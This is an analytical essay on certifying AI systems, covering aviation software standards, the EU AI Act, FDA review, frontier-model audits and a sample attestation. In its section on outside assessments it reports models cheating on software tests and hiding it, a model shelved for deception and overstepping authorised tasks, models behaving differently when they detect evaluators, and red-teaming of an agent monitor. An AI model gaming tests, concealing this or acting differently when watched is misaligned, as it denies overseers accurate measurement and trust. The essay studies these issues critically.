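DO-178C relies on traceability. Each requirement links to more detailed requirements and then to lines of code, and each line of code links back to a requirement. If a system must warn the pilot when another aircraft comes within 500 meters, a reviewer can find the line that compares the distance with 500, and a tester can try 499 and 501. Code that traces to no requirement is a defect, because it might do something nobody asked for.

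*Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes machine-learned functions as "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements". The program that runs a network is short and easy to trace to its requirements, which are to multiply matrices and apply functions such as ReLU. But the network's behavior comes from its weights, and no weight corresponds to a requirement. In an ACAS Xu network, the weights jointly determine the advisories, so a reviewer cannot point to the ones that prevent a particular wrong advisory.

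Test coverage also becomes uninformative. For Level A software, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "A and (B or C)", four tests are enough, instead of all eight combinations. The code for a simple ReLU network contains hardly any decisions except a comparison with zero, repeated for every unit. A single input can exercise every line of that code, so testers could report full coverage after one test.

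A formal proof can replace tracing for a property that someone has written down, such as one of the ten ACAS Xu properties, but it does not replace the search for functions nobody asked for, such as a backdoor.

### Aviation rules for machine learning in late 2026

The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE have run a joint committee on this problem since 2019. An early report from the committee, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examined why developers cannot rely on existing standards for AI. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reports that the committee found those standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and concluded that new means of compliance are necessary.

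The committee's new machine learning standard, designated ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE, is still a draft. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026, but the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting reports, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in mid-2027.

EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) calls the draft a "process standard", so the standard will probably follow DO-178C in setting objectives for the developer's work instead of a failure rate for the model. The committee's web page attributes the difficulty of certifying AI to its "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". This is misleading, because a network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, apart from small rounding differences. The larger problem is that the weights can't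 be traced to requirements.

In Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications build on EASA's earlier concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in which Level 1 systems assist people and Level 2 systems work with them as a team. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, while reinforcement learning and generative AI will follow. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

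Under EASA's approach, the developer defines an operational design domain, the conditions in which the network is meant to operate. For a camera that helps a pilot land, these might include ranges of altitude, visibility and runway lighting. The assessor can then check whether the training and test data represent those conditions. The domain also supplies part of the input distribution that a sampling certificate needs, but it does not give a failure rate by itself.

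### Who assesses a system under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has two main groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as biometrics, hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I lists product laws. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or serves a safety function in one, and the law requires a third-party assessment.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* sets out the assessment procedures that developers, which the EU AI Act calls providers, must follow. A notified body is an assessor that a national authority has designated to carry out these assessments. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the article in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

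| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards applied in full | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, with standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
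| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys | Whoever the product law specifies | 2 August 2028 |
| Products in Section B of Annex I, such as aircraft and machinery | Whoever the sector's own rules specify | Set by those rules |

If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Including an AI component in a Section A product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product law allows self-assessment based on harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still choose it, provided that harmonised standards or official common specifications also cover all the AI requirements.

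Developers who assess themselves follow the three steps in Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*. They verify their quality management system, compare the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and check that the design process and the monitoring after sale match the documentation. In ISO/IEC 17000's terms, the result is a declaration, not a certificate. Under the text the Council of the EU adopted, the developer takes responsibility for the declaration and must keep it for ten years.

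A notified body also examines the quality management system and the documentation, but it has more ways to check them. Annex VII of the Act gives it access to the training and test data, and it can demand further tests or run its own. If other methods are insufficient, it can get access to the trained model and its weights. Its certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products, unless the body renews it after a reassessment.

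Both procedures lead to the CE marking, which a product needs for sale in the EU. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number must follow the marking, so customers can tell whether a third party was involved.

Developers can choose among notified bodies, and a developer that fails with one might try another. Notified bodies must therefore inform one another of certificates they refuse, suspend or withdraw. This requirement addresses the same problem as counting repeated attempts in a sampling test.

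Developers can also avoid an assessment. A developer that concludes its system poses no significant risk, even though its use appears in Annex III, must document the reasons and register the system but does not have to follow Article 43. Systems on the market before the requirements take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. One unit sold before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

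General-purpose models, such as large language models, are subject to separate obligations. Article 43 applies to high-risk systems built on these models, but not to the models on their own.

### What counts as evidence of accuracy and robustness

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and they must resist attacks. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article sets no maximum failure rate, required sample size or confidence level.

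The developer must state in the instructions for use the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a numerical claim about behavior. For example, a hiring tool's instructions might give an accuracy of 91%. Without knowing where the test cases came from, how many there were and what counted as a correct answer, the customer could not tell how the tool would perform on the customer's own applicants. Article 15 instructs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could fill this gap.

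Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists possible evidence of compliance as yes-or-no checks, including whether the developer has documented error rates and recorded the results of robustness tests. These checks make missing tests easy to find, but a system with a high error rate could still pass them if the developer had documented the rate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's robustness and cybersecurity rules.

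### Harmonised standards and the delay

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these general duties into specific ones. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write them at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A developer who follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

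The deadline for the standards moved from April 2025 to August 2026, according to a presentation from the Council of the EU. The requirements were originally due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. In the Digital Omnibus, the EU attributes their postponement to delays in preparing standards and appointing national authorities.

The first standard to appear, EN 18286, concerns quality management systems (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It covers the developer's organisation and sets no level of performance for a model. Digital Policy Alert records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. The standards on risk management and logging were drafts open for comment in May 2026.

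Biometrics developers are affected most directly, because they can assess their own systems only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications. A quality management standard alone does not cover accuracy or robustness, so these developers will need a notified body unless the remaining standards are ready in time.

The standards may also decide in practice what "appropriate" accuracy means, so it matters who writes them. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards organisations develop them.

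### Medical devices and planned changes

Medical regulators come closer to certifying a measured error rate. They often evaluate a "locked" model, whose weights do not change in use, by comparing its answers with a clinical reference. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for eye disease caused by diabetes. In a trial by Abràmoff and colleagues at ten primary care sites, IDx-DR detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and missed about one in eight.

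This result has most of what a certifiable claim needs, including a fixed model, a defined group of patients, a reference for judging errors and a confidence level. The FDA did not guarantee the rate for other clinics or cameras. Most AI devices reach the American market by another route, in which the developer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The clinical evidence for these devices varies.

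A locked model can improve only through an update, which can require a new review. Since 2022, American law has allowed developers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. FDA guidance from 2024 divides the plan into three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A developer might plan to retrain a model on images from a new camera, and commit to releasing the retrained version only if its sensitivity on a new test set stays above a stated level. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make that change without another application.

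The FDA thus approves a procedure for producing later versions and does not test each version itself. Customers have to rely on the developer to run the tests and stay within the limit. The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning after sale. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the developer specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

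### Behavior, procedure and failure rates

| Scheme | Statements about behavior | Statements about procedure | Is a failure rate certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product certification under ISO/IEC 17065 | Whatever the scheme requires | Whatever the scheme requires | Only if the scheme sets one |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None about a particular model | The organisation runs a conforming management system | No |
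| Aircraft software under DO-178C | The software meets its written requirements | The developer met the objectives for its level | Not for software, although the aircraft function has a numerical target |
| AI Act, self-assessment | The developer declares "appropriate" accuracy and robustness | The developer declares that its quality system and documentation comply | No, although the instructions must state accuracy |
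| AI Act, notified body | A third party finds that the documented system meets the same requirements | A third party approves the quality system | No rate is required |
| FDA review of a locked medical model | Measured accuracy in a study, where the FDA requires one | Quality system and any change control plan | The FDA reviews measured error rates but does not guarantee them in use |

### The missing threshold

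Levy and Perl's main criticism is that no major framework for AI defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or gives a method for checking it. They also cite the legal scholar Ebers, who argues that developers under the AI Act largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. Article 43 of the Act supports Ebers's claim for every use listed in Annex III except biometrics.

They add that benchmarks cannot fill the gap. In one study they cite, leading language models switched between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time when the form of a harmful request changed slightly. A developer could therefore pass a test in one format and fail it in another.

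Aviation regulators set a numerical safety threshold, but engineers calculate failure rates only for hardware. For software, regulators accept evidence about the development process, because nobody can measure a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹. Levy and Perl present aviation as proof that regulators can verify numerical safety thresholds for complex systems. Their example is a good argument for setting a threshold, but it is poor evidence that an assessor can measure whether software meets it.

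The same limit on testing is the best argument for process evidence. Reviews and traceability can reveal faults that tests would almost never trigger, so they support claims that testing cannot. Aviation's record suggests that these practices work, but it does not establish a failure rate for software developed with them. Even if airliners had flown a billion hours without a catastrophic failure of such software, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and it would apply to the average of past systems, not to a new one.

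This defence is weaker for neural networks. A reviewer of ordinary code examines what determines the program's behaviour, while a reviewer of training data and procedures examines only what influenced the weights. The same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently. Neural networks also lack a comparable record in critical aircraft functions.

Regulators could set a numerical limit for failures common enough to measure by sampling, and require process evidence for much rarer ones without treating that evidence as proof of a particular failure rate.

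## What outside assessments of frontier models establish

The EU's conformity assessments do not cover general-purpose models on their own. Outside assessment of the most capable ones, known as frontier models, therefore depends mostly on private agreements between developers and assessors, plus a few new American laws.

An assessor could attest that the developer followed its own safety plan, that the developer's statements are accurate, or that the model has a particular property. The first two findings don't show how the model behaves, because a developer can follow a weak plan and report its results accurately.

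### What assessors do now

Much of the published work comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models. The work takes four main forms:

- **Capability tests** measure what a model can do. In 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release.
- **Red-teaming** looks for ways to make a model or its safeguards fail. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another research group, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.
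- **Reviews of risk reports** examine whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusions.
- **Framework checks** compare what a developer did with what its published safety policy requires.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study covers a single month, so its findings do not extend to later models.

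### A capability test of GPT-5.6 Sol

For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) could query the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it generates while working toward an answer. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary.

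METR set out to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* defines this as the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gives the model software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is a curve rising smoothly from 0 to 1. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

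The estimate depended on how METR scored cheating. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. METR estimated h at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is outside the range in which METR trusts the test, and METR considers none of the estimates reliable.

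The evaluation therefore did not establish how long a task the model can handle, but the confirmed examples are enough to show that it cheats. METR also detected more cheating than in any other publicly tested model, though a model that hid its cheating better would have had a lower detected rate.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A longer assessment examined a developer's research rather than one model's behavior. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took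 no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR compared the recent pace of improvement with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace, as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
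| Anthropic's index of benchmark results | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| An analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and called this judgment substantially uncertain.

A doubling in the pace of progress matters because Anthropic's published safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, uses it as a threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently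 meet" the threshold.

METR's estimates cannot settle the disagreement, because 2 is well inside the confidence interval. The policy is also ambiguous. If AI caused 80% of a doubling in pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.8 times its earlier level. So even a check against the developer's own written plan may not produce a clear yes or no.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It adds that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

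The public version of Anthropic's report stated that AI was accelerating research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An assessor who was asked only whether the public statement was accurate might have approved it.

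### Right conclusions from weak evidence

An earlier METR review shows that a developer's conclusion can be right even when its argument is poor. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as negative. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

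An attestation that "the assessor agrees with the developer's report" could mean either that the report proves its conclusion or that the assessor believes the conclusion for other reasons.

An outside review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) would have to weigh several kinds of evidence. The report claims that severe misalignment that broadly affects a model's behavior, and that Anthropic has not noticed, is "very unlikely". It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of the actual training and an alignment assessment. Each of these supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on its own.

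Whether the four kinds of evidence together justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose each is three times as likely to look favorable for a sound model as for a misaligned one. If the four are independent, together they reduce the odds of misalignment by a factor of 81. If one mistake would make all four misleading, the reduction could be as small as a factor of 3. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which could affect more than one kind of evidence.

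Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section of Anthropic's Risk Report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but not check it against the underlying data. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

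### State laws, a federal draft and the White House accord

Illinois, California and Virginia passed laws on third-party audits in 2026. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises them. The Coalition is an advocacy group that commented on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified on the Californian ones.

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, and regulates the auditor's access and the publication of results. Developers must also publish and implement a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the Transparency Coalition, the auditor verifies that a company complies with the law and with safety protocols that the company writes itself.

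California passed two laws on AI assessment. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups, which will set standards for assessors, called "independent verification organisations" in the law. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study of how the state could license auditors, which may lead to a bill in early 2027.

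The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft from US Representative Jay Obernolte, has a section on audits and assessments by independent verification organisations. The draft is not binding.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of oversight:

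1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three and oversees repairs.

President Trump called the accord morally binding and wants companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with accepting responsibility. The accord is separate from the government's own voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework is unpublished.

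| Measure | Status | What the assessor attests |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Compliance with the law and the developer's safety protocols |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law | Depends on standards that working groups have yet to write |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law ordering a study | Nothing yet |
| *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* | Discussion draft | Nothing yet |
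| White House accord | Voluntary | Whether the developer's internal controls work |

None of these measures requires an assessor to attest that a model's failure rate is below a stated limit. The accord comes closest to requiring a claim about behavior, since a control meant to stop a model from hacking other systems works only if the hacking stops. But the assessor could also take "working" to mean that the control runs and produces alerts.

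The companies that signed the accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could resolve this ambiguity. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure are still very hard to design. The Center's article *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) mentions proposals for a single independent or semi-independent testing body. Such a body could hold every developer to the same standard, but an error in its methods would affect all of their assessments.

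### Who accredits and pays the assessor

In *Schellman CEO* (Fortune, November 2026), Avani Desai objects that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business from stricter rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

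Both writers have a commercial interest, but the problem they describe is real. Desai points out, for example, that a firm might help design a developer's controls and then assess them. He wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and independent quality reviews, with accreditation where appropriate. California and Virginia would give the state a say in who may audit, while Trump prefers self-policing, which leaves the choice to the companies.

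Desai accepts that accreditation could exclude smaller developers if assessments are expensive. It is also unclear which profession should set the standard. Technical evaluators understand models and attacks, auditors understand controls and evidence, and Desai thinks neither background alone is enough to assess a whole system. One recent offering combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with a certification that includes retesting AI agents every quarter.

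An assessor who depends on developers' fees has a reason to please them. The Transparency Coalition replies that accounting firms face the same temptation but risk their reputations, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But that risk did not lead Arthur Andersen to catch the fraud in time.

An assessor funded by donations can avoid charging developers fees, but it still depends on them for access. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and it acknowledges that AI companies have supplied both access and free use of their models. A developer unhappy with a review could decline the next one unless the law required it.

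### How much access is enough

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports several objections. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Chiodo also wants the audit team to include an expert for every role in the development team.

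But working closely with a developer's staff can make an assessor less willing to criticise them. Chiodo expects embedded auditors to befriend the people they audit, and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A possible compromise is to rotate the auditors who work on site and have their conclusions reviewed by colleagues who never visited.

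Redaction is the other main dispute. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not a finding just because it was unfavorable. Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions anyway. In the assessment at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

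Developers have some reason to be cautious about sharing secrets, since these can leak from any outside assessor. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers can then see how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check the evidence themselves.

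More access to the model does not solve every problem either. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found that models gave slightly more cautious answers on average when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Chiodo therefore wants to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect an assessor. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples of real use do not let people anticipate new problems.

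### Whether a certificate would mislead the public

Desai warns that customers could mistake a favorable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. The Center for Democracy and Technology goes further in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, warning that a badly designed system of assessment could protect AI companies more than people. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

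Supporters of AI audits, such as the Transparency Coalition, often compare them with financial audits. The comparison is useful for setting rules on auditor independence, but less useful for interpreting an audit's result. Financial auditors check a company's statements about past transactions against established accounting standards. Customers who hear that a model has passed an audit will probably take it as a prediction of how the model will behave, and no comparable standard supports that prediction.

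If assessors withheld limited findings, the public would have only the developer's account. METR's criticism of the February risk report, for instance, exposed a miscounted answer and a weak argument. Stating an assessment's scope and omissions as prominently as its favorable results would preserve this outside check and make the findings less likely to mislead people.

### Why OpenAI could refuse to release GPT-6.1 Astra

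In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of the company's standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

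The decision did not require proof that the model would cause harm in use. Suppose a developer's standard allows deception in at most 1% of test tasks, and a model deceives in 30 of 1,000. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a lower limit of about 2.2% for the deception rate at 95% confidence. The model therefore almost certainly breaks the standard on tasks of this kind, which is enough to refuse release under the developer's rules.

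If the model had deceived in none of the 1,000 tasks, the upper limit on its rate of deception would have been about 0.3%, but only for the same kind of task. An assessor therefore cannot certify that a model is safe in general from any number of passed tests of the same kind, though a single failure can justify holding the model back.

OpenAI ran the tests itself, so this was not a third-party finding. Outside assessors could apply the same rule if the developer published its standard before testing and committed to respecting the result. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but the release alone does not establish that this model is free of the earlier one's problems.

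### A sample attestation

The following statement concerns an invented model. An assessor could support every sentence with existing methods.

> Assessor A examined model M from 5 October to 13 November 2026. M consists of the weights with commitment 7c1e, system prompt S, filter F and tools T. The developer states that A's queries and customers' queries both go to M, but A has not verified this. The developer let A query M without limit, read 212 internal documents and interview 14 employees, but did not give A access to the weights. A chose 10,000 customers at random from the developer's log for September 2026, without checking whether the log was complete, and gave M one randomly chosen prompt from each. Classifier C flagged 131 responses as violations of the developer's published rules, version 4, and A's reviewers confirmed 4 of them. For prompts drawn this way, the rate of confirmed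 violations is at most 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Six red-teamers spent a total of 400 hours trying to make M break the rules and found two methods that work, which Annex B describes. The developer's safety framework requires five tests before release. A found records of all five and repeated two, with results inside the margins the developer had stated. A also compared the 31 figures in the developer's risk report with the documents it had received and found one error, which the developer has corrected. A gives no failure rate for other kinds of use or for deliberate attacks, and its methods cannot show that M has no backdoor or hidden aim. The developer paid A a fixed fee before the tests began. The developer also removed one passage from the annexes, but none of A's conclusions depends on it. This statement expires on 13 May 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the weights, S, F or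 T.

The statement never calls M safe or aligned, because A has no evidence for such a broad claim. It also leaves out that A "found no backdoor", which would be true but could reassure readers even though A's methods would probably have missed one.

Outside assessors rely on the developer's word for which model they are testing. A cryptographic proof or hardware attestation could verify that claim, but would require extra resources.

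A took one prompt per customer to keep the tests independent. This weights every customer equally, so the rate across all traffic could differ. With 4 failures in 10,000 tests, the exact upper limit is about 0.092%, which the statement rounds up. The limit applies only to "confirmed violations" because C may miss some. If C missed a fifth of them, the limit for all violations would be about 0.11%.

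The statement gives the red team's size and hours instead of a percentage, so readers can judge how thorough the search was.

A reports finding records of five tests under the framework. A does not state that the developer ran all five, because a dishonest developer could forge records. The two repeated tests are stronger evidence. A also does not say that these are the right tests, which would require a separate judgment about the framework.

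A's fee was fixed, so it did not depend on the result, although A might still hope for more work from the same client. The fixed expiry date is necessary even if the developer never changes M, because customers will start using M for new purposes and attackers will find new methods.
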